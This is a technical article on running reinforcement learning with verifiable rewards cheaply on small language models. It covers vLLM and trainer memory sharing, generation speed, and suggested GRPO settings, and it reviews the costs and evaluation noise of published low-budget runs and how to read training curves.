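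Reserving separate memory for vLLM and the trainer still wastes space, because each program's share sits unused while the other runs. TRL's sleep mode (`vllm_enable_sleep_mode=True`) moves vLLM's weights and cache out of GPU memory during the update. Moving data back and forth adds some time.

Unsloth's trainer and vLLM share one copy of the weights, and its Standby feature lets them take turns using the remaining memory. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* tests Standby with Qwen3-4B on a T4, a 16 GB card that Google's Colab offers for free. With vLLM's share of memory set to 0.7, Standby cut memory use from about 15.1 to 13 GB, and speed stayed about the same (29 steps in 40 minutes, compared with 28 in 39). At a share of 0.8 or more, the run worked only with Standby.

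These are again the vendor's own measurements, and the T4 tests used only two answers per problem, the smallest group that GRPO can learn from. A test closer to normal use generated eight answers per problem with Qwen2.5-3B on a 40 GB A100. Standby raised the maximum sequence length from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, and Unsloth says TRL reached only 1,000 at the same batch size.

TRL and Unsloth show that vLLM and training can share a GPU. The Lambda guide warns that they can't do so efficiently, and its script falls back to much slower generation when it finds only one card. The guide's vLLM process took up 65 GB because the script reserved 85% of an 80 GB card for it. If each of the run's 128 answers per step stayed within the training limit of 1,024 tokens, their cache needed at most 3.8 GB. The training GPU used about 12 GB, so the whole run would probably have fit on a single 24 GB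 card, at a lower speed.

### Why generation takes so long

During training, the whole answer is already available, so the GPU can process all its tokens in parallel. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for every new token. A card that reads 1,000 GB per second, about the speed of an RTX 4090, needs at least 3 milliseconds to read a 1.5B model once, so an answer of 2,048 tokens takes at least about 6 seconds. Generating 64 answers one after another would take more than six minutes.

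Generating the 64 answers together is far faster because the GPU reads the weights once per step for all of them. It also has to read their caches, which together average 1.9 GB if every answer runs to the limit, so each step takes about 5 milliseconds and the whole batch about 10 seconds. Real engines are slower, but the calculation shows why batching is so important.

Hugging Face's `generate` function works in batches, but an answer that finishes early leaves its place empty until the longest one is done. vLLM fills that place with the next answer straight away. It also divides the cache into small blocks and allocates them as the answers grow, a technique called PagedAttention, so short answers don't reserve space they never use. Unsloth reports that vLLM generates up to 11 times faster, and the Lambda guide gives a figure of 10 to 24 times. The gain depends on how many answers run at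 once and how much their lengths vary.

Generation speed still depends heavily on the GPU. For Llama 3.2 3B in 4-bit precision, Unsloth reports about 4,000 tokens per second on a 40 GB A100 and 300 on a T4. At those rates, generating 64 answers of 2,048 tokens takes 33 seconds on the A100 and more than 7 minutes on the T4. Over 300 steps, generation alone would take under 3 hours on the A100 and about 36 hours on the T4. Most answers end before the limit, so actual generation times would be shorter.

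vLLM has to match the installed version of TRL. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* supports vLLM 0.16.0 to 0.24.0, and the command that starts a separate vLLM server differs between Hugging Face's own pages (`trl vllm-serve` in some, `vllm serve` in another). It is also worth setting `vllm_max_model_length` to the longest prompt plus the answer limit. Otherwise vLLM plans for the model's full context, which may be much longer than the cache can hold.

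### Generating and training at the same time

With two GPUs, one can generate the next batch while the other trains on the previous one. If generation takes 30 seconds and training takes 10, each step takes 30 seconds instead of 40. At best, when both take equally long, this halves the time per step.

In asynchronous training, the answers come from a slightly older policy. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* therefore calls a correction for the difference in probabilities necessary for convergence. NVIDIA's asynchronous mode also doesn't allow generation and training to share GPUs. Axolotl's *vLLM Serving for GRPO Training* recommends sending new weights from the trainer to vLLM every three to five updates for most setups, since longer intervals mean fewer transfers but make the answers more outdated.

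Someone with one GPU can't use any of this. Even with two, it is better to start with synchronous training, because outdated answers can't cause it to fail.

### When the two engines disagree

Synchronous training has a milder form of the same problem. vLLM and the trainer round at different points and add numbers in a different order, so they compute different probabilities for the same tokens. This mismatch biases the gradient and can destabilize a run.

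TRL's default correction may be sequence masking rather than truncated importance sampling. The text of Hugging Face's guide describes the latter, but the parameter list gives the default mode as `sequence_mask` with an upper bound of 3. In this mode, TRL multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer, uses the product as the answer's weight and discards the answer if the product exceeds 3.

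This can affect long answers more than short ones. If the two log-probabilities differ randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token, the filter would discard about 0.4% of answers with 2,000 tokens and about 5% of those with 10,000. This rarely matters for the answer lengths that fit on small GPUs, but `token_truncate` is a milder choice for runs with very long answers. SWIFT's *Training Inference Mismatch*, a guide to another library, also describes KL measurements between the two engines that can show whether the mismatch is growing.

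Other fixes make the engines agree more closely. MiniMax had its generation engine compute the last layer in 32-bit precision. TRL can do this for the policy and reference models, but not if they share weights between the input embeddings and the last layer, as Qwen2.5-1.5B does. Special versions of vLLM's calculations can make the engines' results identical, though Hugging Face noted a large loss of speed as of November 2025. On a small budget, the default correction is enough to start with, as long as both engines use the same weights. Generating with 4-bit weights while training with 16-bit ones would make the mismatch much larger.

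### Starting configurations

The settings below are untested starting points based on the arithmetic above, and they leave some memory free. Each assumes gradient checkpointing, no KL penalty and a trainer that processes one answer at a time.

| Hardware | Model and method | Answer limit | Answers per update | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB card | 1.5B, LoRA rank 16 | 1,024 tokens | 64 | same GPU, vLLM share 0.4 |
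| 24 GB card | 1.5B or 3B, LoRA rank 32 | 2,048 tokens | 64 | same GPU, share 0.3 or 0.4 |
| one 80 GB GPU | 1.5B with full training, or 7B with LoRA | 4,096 tokens | 128 | same GPU, share 0.3 or 0.4 |
| two 80 GB GPUs | 3B with full training, or 14B with LoRA | 4,096 to 8,192 tokens | 128 or more | one GPU for vLLM, one for training |

An 8B model with 4-bit weights also fits on a 24 GB card. This is easiest with Unsloth, which shares one copy of the weights instead of keeping two. Full training of an 8B model takes 128 GB for the weights, gradients and optimizer alone, so it doesn't fit even on the two-GPU machine unless the software splits these between the cards or moves some of them to main memory.

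For the 24 GB card and a 1.5B model, the TRL settings look like this:

```python
peft_config = LoraConfig(r=32, lora_alpha=32, target_modules="all-linear")

training_args = GRPOConfig(
    per_device_train_batch_size=1,
    gradient_accumulation_steps=64,
    num_generations=8,
    max_completion_length=2048,
    learning_rate=1e-5,
    beta=0.0,
    bf16=True,
    use_vllm=True,
    vllm_gpu_memory_utilization=0.3,
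    vllm_max_model_length=2560,
)
```

The first three settings give eight problems per update, with eight answers each. By default, TRL processes eight answers at a time without gradient accumulation, so on one GPU each update uses a single problem and is wasted whenever all eight answers get the same score.

`bf16=True` works on NVIDIA's RTX 30 series, the A100 and anything newer. Older cards such as the T4 need `fp16=True`. If the run still doesn't fit in memory, sleep mode is the first thing to try because it doesn't change what the policy learns. The next options are a lower answer limit or a smaller model.

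### When to rent a GPU or use a hosted service

A hosted training service runs the GPUs itself, and the customer sends it problems, rewards and settings. If the service bills by the token, the comparison with a rented machine is simple. A machine that costs $c$ dollars per hour and processes $v$ tokens per second, averaged over the whole time it is rented, costs

$$\frac{10^6 \times c}{3600 \times v}$$

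dollars per million tokens. The Lambda guide paid about $6.38 an hour for two H100s. At an average of 2,000 tokens per second through generation and training together, that comes to $0.89 per million tokens. If the machine sits idle half the time while someone fixes the verifier, it is $1.77. The hosted service is cheaper if its combined price for generating and training on a million tokens is lower than that.

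Hosted services therefore suit short experiments with long pauses between them best, as well as models too large for one or two GPUs. Rented machines are better value for long runs that keep the GPU busy. They also give full control over the loss and the generation engine, which a hosted service may not offer.

Someone who already owns a suitable card will rarely save money with either. A GPU that draws 450 watts uses about 14 cents of electricity per hour at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour. Even at 500 tokens per second, that is less than 8 cents per million tokens. The reason to pay is therefore to train faster or to train a larger model. It makes sense to test the verifier and the settings at home with a small model before renting a larger GPU, because the rental charges continue while the user looks for a bug.

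## What published low-budget runs cost and achieved

Published prices for small RLVR runs range from $9 to several thousand dollars. The lowest prices come from runs that started with a distilled model, which had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's answers. Those prices exclude what DeepSeek and others spent to develop most of that ability. Runs that start from a base model, or a model with only basic instruction training, are a better test of what cheap reinforcement learning can do by itself.

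Four teams worked with distilled models of 1.5 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) trained one on four GPUs within 24 hours. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA on two GPUs. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained DeepScaleR, raising the token limit in stages. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran one plain recipe on 32 GPUs for about 15 days. The table also includes Raschka's textbook run and the reinforcement learning stage of Karpathy's nanochat. The model card *nanochat-d34-rl* documents that stage on a larger nanochat model.

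| Run | Starting model | Problems | Reward | Compute | Cost | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Qwen3-0.6B base | 12,000 | correctness | – | – | 15% to 47%, MATH-500 |
| nanochat | its own small chat model | GSM8K | correctness | – | – | 4.6% to 7.6%, GSM8K |
| nanochat, larger | its own 2.2B chat model | GSM8K | correctness | 8 A100s | – | 13.3% to 23.1%, GSM8K |
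| Tina | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 7,000 | correctness, format | 2 L40S, 8 GPU hours | $9 | 41.2% to 50.6%, six tests |
| Open-RS3 (Dang and Ngo's best average) | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 7,000 | correctness scaled by length, format | 4 A40s, 96 GPU hours | $42 | 48.9% to 56.3%, five tests |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 40,000 | correctness | 8 to 32 A100s, 3,800 GPU hours | $4,500 | 48.9% to 57.0%, five tests |
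| JustRL | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 17,000 | correctness | 32 A800s, 11,520 GPU hours | about $13,600 | 37.7% to 54.9%, nine tests |
| JustRL | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B (distilled) | 17,000 | correctness | 32 A800s, 11,520 GPU hours | about $13,600 | 56.7% to 64.3%, nine tests |

JustRL's cost is an estimate based on DeepScaleR's price of about $1.18 per GPU hour. Each row comes from one training run. The averages cover different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. For example, the same distilled model starts at 37.7%, 41.2% or 48.9%, depending on the tests.

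### Runs that start without distilled reasoning

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced DeepSeek's R1-Zero method on Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues also used. A script prepares the puzzles and simple arithmetic checks the answers, so the data and the verifier cost almost nothing. An example command in the repository trains a 3B Qwen2.5 model on two GPUs. Gandhi and colleagues reached about 60% with Qwen2.5-3B, which gives a rough idea of what to expect. TinyZero is a cheap way to see the method work, but a high score on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence about performance on mathematics in general.

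Raschka's run has the largest gain in the table, 32 points. He reports that the trained model is about as good as Qwen's own reasoning model of similar size. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish and to give the answer in the expected form, which a base model does unreliably. Hou's untrained model also gained a lot from a better prompt alone. Raschka's longer runs were unstable.

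Nanochat lets the reader see every training stage that comes before reinforcement learning. Willison (2025) reports Karpathy's estimate that a node with eight H100s costs about $24 an hour, so training a model that can hold a conversation takes four hours and costs about $100. The default run leaves out reinforcement learning. Adding it raised the small model's GSM8K accuracy by 3 percentage points, or about 40 more correct answers out of 1,319, and the 2.2B model's accuracy by almost 10 points.

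The larger model's higher pass rate may explain part of the difference. *pretraining priors d26 rl*, the model card of another nanochat model, lists 467 steps for this stage, each with 16 questions and 16 answers per question, and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. If sampled answers are correct as often as test answers, the small model starts out getting all 16 answers wrong on 47% of questions, compared with 10% for the 2.2B model.

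With the same settings, this stage is cheap because it generates only about 120,000 answers, totaling at most 31 million tokens. JustRL's run, which started from DeepSeek's model, generated about 9 million answers, most of them thousands of tokens long.

### The $42 runs and a second opinion on their scores

Dang and Ngo tried three setups. In the first, they trained on 18,615 competition problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and accuracy on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, rose from 63% to 70%. The second used 7,000 problems, including 1,000 easier ones, and accuracy reached 80%. The third used the same 7,000 problems but scaled the correctness reward by length, and accuracy reached 72.5%.

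All three models peaked early, and accuracy fell after 150 to 200 steps, so Dang and Ngo published the checkpoint from step 100 as Open-RS1 and those from step 50 as Open-RS2 and Open-RS3. The first setup covered 500 steps in 24 hours. At that pace, 50 steps take about two and a half hours and cost $4.

In their abstract, Dang and Ngo highlight Open-RS3's score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The test has 30 problems, so the lead is less than one problem. The starting scores in the comparison also come from other teams' evaluations, whereas Dang and Ngo tested their own models with different software. Wang and colleagues later tested all the models the same way, with one answer per problem.

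| Model | Gain in its developers' comparison | Gain when Wang and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 4.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Open-RS2 | 6.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Open-RS3 | 7.4 points | 4.9 points |
| DeepScaleR | 8.1 points | 7.6 points |

Open-RS2's 80% on AMC fell to 62.5%, the same score as the untrained model. DeepScaleR's gain held up much better, and the JustRL team found a similar gain of 7.2 points over nine tests. The tests differ between the columns, but the run of 3,800 GPU hours produced a more dependable improvement than the runs of 96 hours.

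### The $9 model

Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on several existing datasets. Their best model was trained on Open-RS2's problems, with four rollouts per problem and a limit of 3,584 tokens. Its average score on six tests rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. The improvement of "more than 20%" in the abstract is this gain relative to the starting score.

The 50.6% score came from the checkpoint at step 450. The checkpoints before and after it scored 43.6% and 43.1%, and the average over all 17 checkpoints was 46.0%. The policy can't have truly improved by seven points and lost the gain within 100 small steps, so most of that peak is probably luck. Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions includes that luck in the reported result.

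The starting score also looks low by chance. The untrained model solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (23.3%) with one attempt at each, while JustRL reports an average of 29.9% over 32 attempts. Replacing the single-attempt scores for AIME 2024 and 2025 with JustRL's averages gives a starting average of 43.2%. That leaves a gain of about 3 points for a typical checkpoint, though the correction is rough because the evaluation settings differ somewhat.

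The training schedule supports the same conclusion. The checkpoint at step 50 already scored 47.7%, while the learning rate was still warming up towards $10^{-6}$. Most entries of the adapter's $B$ matrix, which start at zero, could have reached only about 0.000015 by then. It is hard to see how such a small change could add six points.

Given this noise, the differences the paper reports between settings are also too small to guide a choice. Wang and colleagues report best-checkpoint averages between 47.0% and 48.9% for LoRA ranks from 4 to 64, and between 47.9% and 48.5% for three learning rates. They suggest that Dr. GRPO learns faster than GRPO because its best checkpoint came at step 150 instead of step 500. But Dr. GRPO's average rose from 41.6% at step 100 to 49.5% at step 150, then fell to 46.0% at step 200.

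*Tina* does show what the computation costs. Two 48 GB cards, shared between training and vLLM, completed each step within about a minute. More steps didn't reliably help. A LoRA run on DeepScaleR's 40,000 problems cost $84 and reached 48.4% at step 1,000, then dropped to 34.5% at step 2,500, well below the untrained model.

### DeepScaleR and its rising token limit

Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's settings for a 1.5B model, with answers of 32,000 tokens or more and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 A100 hours, which would cost about $83,000 at their hourly price. They needed only 3,800 hours because they started from the distilled model and trained with short answers first. The model card, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, lists the training stages.

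| Token limit | Steps | GPUs | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 to 1,040 | 8 | 22.9% to 33% |
| 16,000 | 1,040 to 1,520 | 32 | 33% to 43% |
| 24,000 | from 1,520 | 32 | 38% to 43% |

The untrained model scores 28.8% in the final evaluation but 22.9% at the start of this table, presumably because the 8,000-token limit cut off some correct answers. The policy then learned to finish within the limit, and by the end of the stage it had passed 28.8%. This stage accounted for about 60% of the steps and used a quarter as many GPUs as the later stages. Raising the limit then gave the policy more tokens to use on harder problems.

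The second-to-last stage ends with a score of 43% but the last begins at 38%, so it is unclear how much the last stage added. Luo and colleagues' estimate combines the savings from distillation and staging, and they did not run a version with a fixed limit to separate the two. Staging is still attractive for someone with one GPU, because the early steps take little compute and a mistake in the verifier or the prompt will show up during them.

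### JustRL's plain recipe

By late 2025, many projects were training small models with multiple stages, temperature changes, length penalties and resets of the reference model. He et al. left all of these out. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem, a right-or-wrong reward from a simple text-based checker, a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. They didn't filter the problems by difficulty. Their one addition was DAPO's higher clipping bound of 1.28.

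DeepSeek's distilled model improved in accuracy over 4,380 training steps and finished 1.8 points above ProRL-V2, a competitor trained in nine stages. Its average answer shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 in the first 1,000 steps, although the reward had no length term. The same settings also worked for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B.

Dang and Ngo saw accuracy decline after 200 steps with the same DeepSeek model, but the decline isn't inevitable for a model of that size. JustRL differed in too many ways to show what caused the decline. It allowed about four times as many tokens per answer, and each step used 2,048 answers, compared with 32 in *Tina*.

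The claim that JustRL needed half the compute of its competitors is less certain. He et al. counted every answer at the maximum length and assumed that the competitors' dynamic sampling discarded half of the groups. Without the assumption about discarded groups, JustRL and ProRL-V2 used about the same amount of compute by this measure.

Two further JustRL runs tested common additions. A penalty for answers near the token limit lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient verifier as well lowered it to 45%. JustRL's developers suggest that a strict verifier may push the model towards more precise work. That conflicts with Huang and colleagues' finding that accepting more correct answers improved training. The JustRL result is weak evidence against fixing false negatives, because the developers tested the lenient verifier only once, together with the penalty.

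OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, the other starting model, averaged 56.7% on the nine tests before any reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's model reached 54.9% after 11,520 GPU hours of it. Downloading the better distilled model would therefore have achieved a higher average than the whole run, though OpenMath-Nemotron scored lower on a few tests, such as Minerva, a set of university-level science problems. It makes sense to test the newest small models on the target task before starting a run, because one of them may already perform as well as an older model would after training.

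### What the quoted prices leave out

The $9 for Tina covers $8 of training up to step 450 and $1 to evaluate that checkpoint, which assumes the best checkpoint is already known. Training for the full pass and evaluating all the checkpoints cost $31. All the experiments in the paper cost $526, including $130 for evaluation. The $526 is the price of repeating the published experiments, so it doesn't include abandoned attempts.

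Dang and Ngo's $42 likewise covers one 24-hour run, so three would cost $126. It excludes the filtering they did before training, when they used a 1.5B model and two 7B models to remove easy or unsuitable questions from about 70,000 candidates. JustRL's two extra runs lasted more than 3,000 steps each. At the main run's pace, they would have taken about 15,800 GPU hours in total, more than the main run.

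Published compute figures rarely include failed jobs. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on mixing pretraining data, reports about 34,000 GPU hours for its experiments and about 51,000 for the whole project, including preliminary work and failures. That project didn't involve reinforcement learning, but adding 50% to the planned budget is a reasonable minimum for a first RLVR run, because the prompt, verifier and learning rate all need testing.

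Dollar figures also depend on who calculates them. Dang and Ngo put DeepScaleR's cost at $3,629, based on eight A100s running for 240 hours. That is 1,920 GPU hours, about half the 3,800 that Luo and colleagues report, and the price per GPU hour is 60% higher than theirs. GPU hours, given with the type of card, are better for comparing runs than dollars.

The largest cost left out is that of the distilled starting model. Users don't have to pay again for DeepSeek's work on it, but the results of that work can't be credited to a low-budget run.

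### The scale of a large open run

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, gives an unusually full account of training time. The final reinforcement learning runs for the 32B reasoning model lasted about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

Those 21 days come to about 113,000 GPU hours, 10 times as many as one JustRL run, 30 times as many as DeepScaleR and almost 1,200 times as many as Dang and Ngo's. At $3 per hour, the H100 price in Karpathy's estimate, they would cost about $340,000. The comparison is approximate because the GPUs differ and a 32B model needs far more computation per token than a 1.5B model.

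Preparation took even more GPU hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the same models' energy use, reports that the developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data, though these GPUs were older and slower. Some of that time went into data for SFT and preference training, and some into finding problems that the model already solved too often to learn from. Choosing problems takes a meaningful share of the compute at every scale.

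### What small budgets have bought

The dependable gains so far are on the kind of task the verifier checked. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the 2.2B nanochat model answered 74% more GSM8K questions correctly, but its scores on two sets of school science questions fell by less than a point. In *qwen grpo r5*, cmpatino reports 70.9% on GSM8K after training against that benchmark's own scorer, and advises reading the result as skill at GSM8K-like arithmetic rather than general mathematical ability. He and colleagues tested only mathematics.

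Low-budget training can also work outside mathematics. Jayadas and colleagues at Leiden clearly improved small search agents for about $120 to $140 a run. Theirs is one of the few cheap results with several seeds per setup, and it used a more recent model than the 2025 runs in the table.

No run in the table shows that a small budget can teach long, reliable reasoning to a small model that lacked it. Raschka's run started from a base model and reached 47% on MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scores about 83% before any reinforcement learning. The distilled model is larger, but the gap is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that small models gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning.

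*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation for why narrow gains can take little compute. It compares models token by token before and after training, and concludes that reinforcement learning mostly changes a few uncertain choices in favor of tokens that were already likely under the base model. The paper also presents a method that fine-tunes the model only at those points, using the model's own answers, and reports that it matches reinforcement learning on mathematics tests with a small fraction of the compute. The method's own developers produced this evidence, and they used the same noisy benchmarks as the other small runs.

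Repeating a run with different seeds is often the best use of a little extra money. A full run of Tina's best setup, with every checkpoint evaluated, cost $31. Running three seeds would have cost $93, about as much as Tina's single run on DeepScaleR's problems, and would have shown how much of the gain depended on the seed.

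## Reading the training curves and repairing a failing run

Several of the low-budget runs peaked within a few hundred steps and then got worse. A training log can show such a decline early enough to stop the run, and often helps narrow down the cause, but only if it records more than the average reward.

### What to log

TRL records most of the useful quantities without extra code. Held-out accuracy needs a separate test on problems that the run doesn't train on.

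| Quantity | Name in TRL's log | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| each reward separately | `rewards/.../mean` | which part of the reward is growing | whether the verifier is right |
| groups with equal scores | `frac_reward_zero_std` | how much of the batch teaches nothing | whether those groups are all right or all wrong |
| answer length | `completions/mean_length` | how much the model writes | whether the extra text helps |
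| truncated answers | `completions/clipped_ratio` | how many answers hit the token limit | whether they would have been correct |
| entropy | `entropy` | how varied the next-token choices are | whether the variety is useful |
| clip fraction | `clip_ratio/region_mean` | how many tokens clipping affects | anything at all, if each batch gets one update |
| KL | `kl` | how far the policy has moved from the reference model | whether the move was an improvement |
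| held-out accuracy | none | whether the model solves new problems | small changes, which may be noise |

The two names containing "clip" are easy to confuse. TRL records KL only if `beta` is above zero. A very small `beta` is enough, and it has little effect on training as long as each batch contains some groups with differing scores.

A total reward can rise for a long time without much gain in correctness. *GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B* reports that the total rose from about 0.7 to 2.5 in a run on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The format reward reached its maximum within a few hundred of the 3,738 steps, while correctness rose slowly and was still rising at the end. Accuracy improved by 47 points when the test required the exact format, but by only 16.7 points when it didn't, so about 30 points came from formatting. In cmpatino's run, the format reward passed 95% of its maximum within about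 25 steps.

Even the correctness reward is hard to read from one step to the next. If a step has 64 answers and the policy is right 40% of the time, chance alone moves the average by about six points in either direction. Differences in problem difficulty add more noise, so the curve needs smoothing. The average also depends on which problems the code selects. If the code keeps choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time, the reward stays near 0.5 however much the policy improves.

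Learning has stopped once the average correctness reward reaches 1.0, so Raschka's Manning chapter recommends ending the run or switching to harder problems. Learning slows well before that point because, at a pass rate of 95%, two-thirds of groups of eight are already entirely correct.

Raschka also tracks the standard deviation of the advantages, but after GRPO's normalization it adds little information beyond the share of groups with differing scores. In those groups, dividing by the scores' standard deviation brings the advantages' standard deviation to about 1, whether one answer is correct or half of them are. In a group with equal scores it is 0, so its average over many groups almost equals that share. Normalized advantages also can't produce the very large values that Raschka warns are a sign of unstable updates. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its advantages' standard deviation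 does vary with the pass rate.

Held-out accuracy is the only curve that measures the goal, and a small test is enough to track it during training. With 64 answers per training step, testing on 200 held-out problems every 50 steps adds about 6% to the number of answers generated. The standard error is about 3.5 points at 40% accuracy, which is small enough to catch a serious decline. Raschka advises against measuring held-out accuracy during training because it takes so long, but his textbook tests on 500 problems.

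### Why the loss says so little

In most machine learning, a falling loss means that the model is improving. In GRPO, the loss is only a formula whose gradient points in the right direction, and its value has no such meaning. With one update per batch and TRL's default averaging over tokens, the loss without a KL penalty is

$$-\frac{\sum_i A_i\,|y_i|}{\sum_i |y_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is an answer's advantage and $|y_i|$ its length. In a group with three correct answers of 200 tokens and five wrong ones of 400, the loss is +0.28. If the correct answers have 400 tokens and the wrong ones 200, it is −0.33, although the policy is equally accurate in both cases. With the original GRPO's averaging within each answer, the loss is always zero at the first update.

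In a short log in Raschka's chapter, the loss rises as the model improves. The loss is 0 in the first two steps, when every answer is wrong, and 3.32 in the fifth, when half are right. A sudden spike in the loss can still point to a numerical problem or a very large update.

### Measuring entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

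$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

When two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69, and it falls to 0.06 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. In Raschka's example with a vocabulary of seven tokens, the most likely token has a probability of 49% and the entropy is 1.37. Since $e^{1.37} \approx 3.9$, the policy is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The training code averages the entropy over all the tokens in the answers.

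The change in entropy from a run's starting value is a better guide than a fixed threshold. As a rule of thumb, Raschka considers entropy below 0.5 nearly deterministic and values from 1 to 2 typical of stable training, but his own model made its fastest gains early in training, while its entropy was low and flat.

### Raschka's four longer runs

In his chapter for Manning, Raschka runs the simple GRPO code from his previous chapter for 500 training steps, then changes one part at a time. The first three experiments start from the base version of Qwen3-0.6B. Each step uses a single problem, answers can have up to 1,024 tokens, and the reported accuracies on MATH-500 are approximate. Each result comes from one run, and Raschka cautions that firm conclusions would require repeating the runs and averaging the results.

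**The basic run** had no clipping and no KL penalty. Held-out accuracy rose quickly from about 15% during the first 50 steps, then improved little and eventually declined, staying mostly between 30 and 40%. The loss spiked about halfway through, and the answers became shorter just before step 400. Harder training problems can't explain the decline, because the test questions were the same each time. In a run where Raschka used the same method and also logged entropy, the entropy began to rise after about step 200. He reads this as fairly healthy exploration because the training reward was still rising. But held-out accuracy was falling in the basic run, so the extra randomness may have been part of the problem.

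The run with **clipping** had no drop around step 400. The code samples eight answers, updates the policy, samples eight more from the *old* policy and updates again. Clipping can affect only the second update. The chapter uses DeepSeek-R1's loose limit of an elevenfold rise in probability but applies it to the whole answer, so a 500-token answer reaches the limit when each token's probability rises by only about 0.5%. Clipping may therefore have taken effect often, but the comparison has only one run with clipping and one without, so the improvement could also be luck.

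**Adding a KL penalty** ended in collapse. Accuracy reached about 40% in the first 50 steps, but the answers kept getting longer, the loss exploded, and the reward fell to zero around step 200. By the end, the model was writing random tokens and solved none of the test questions. Raschka offers two explanations. The penalty is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so it is larger for long answers and may have encouraged longer answers. Once every answer earned zero reward, the advantages vanished and the penalty supplied the only gradient.

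The chapter's code has a more basic fault. Its penalty is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, computed on answers that have already been sampled. The reference model's part is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \big(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y).$$

Minimizing this makes every sampled answer less likely, however likely the reference model finds it, so the penalty never pulls the policy back towards its starting point. If the answers are sampled from the policy's exact probabilities, these pushes average out to zero and only add noise. If the sampler uses a temperature below 1 or discards unlikely tokens, they steadily push the policy away from its preferred tokens, which would explain the gibberish. Raschka found that reducing the penalty's coefficient from 0.02 to 0.001 didn't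 help enough. He also mentions a version from DeepSeek-V3.2 that multiplies the penalty by a probability ratio, which brings the reference model back into the gradient. TRL's estimate also avoids the fault, because its gradient is zero wherever the two models agree.

A correct KL penalty can still do harm in groups with equal scores, where it only pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Tattersall (2026), in *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply multi-digit numbers, using LoRA on one A100 for up to 24 hours per model. The baseline became unstable partway through training. Turning the penalty off for groups with equal scores improved results substantially, as did sampling more problems of the types the model was just learning to solve, but adopting DAPO's changes did not. The best model solved 69% of problems with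 two five-digit numbers, up from 0% before training. As before, only one model was trained for each variant.

**A format reward** gave the model 1 point for putting its reasoning between the right tags, as much as for a correct answer. Raschka used the reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B for this run because the base model had never seen the tags. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the answers became shorter, while the average reward stayed about the same. He suggests the model got too much reward for the format.

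The token limit may also have contributed. An answer cut off before its closing tag normally loses both rewards, so the format reward doubled the incentive to finish within 1,024 tokens. A model that had learned to reason at length could meet that limit by shortening its reasoning. Logging the share of truncated answers would have tested this explanation.

### Entropy collapse

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes entropy collapse as a rapid decline in entropy that limits exploration. The answers in a group become nearly identical, so they tend to earn the same score, and the policy stops learning even on problems it gets wrong.

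A choice between two tokens shows how this happens. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is 0.50. If an update raises the likelier token to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.33, and if it raises the rarer one to 30%, the entropy grows to 0.61. For any number of tokens, a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{p}(\log p,\ \Delta z),$$

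where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the update favors tokens that are already likely. This is common in RLVR, because a policy that has begun to solve a problem usually reaches the accepted answer by its preferred route.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses theory and experiments to trace the collapse mainly to tokens in answers that scored above their group's average. This fits the two-token example, because most sampled tokens are likely ones, and rewarding likely tokens concentrates the probabilities while penalizing them spreads the probabilities out. The paper proposes Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which adjusts the weight of the above-average tokens in the loss as training proceeds. This controls entropy and, according to the paper, improves performance. More severe collapse was also associated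 with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. A model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on about 17,000, so a small problem set need not hurt performance.

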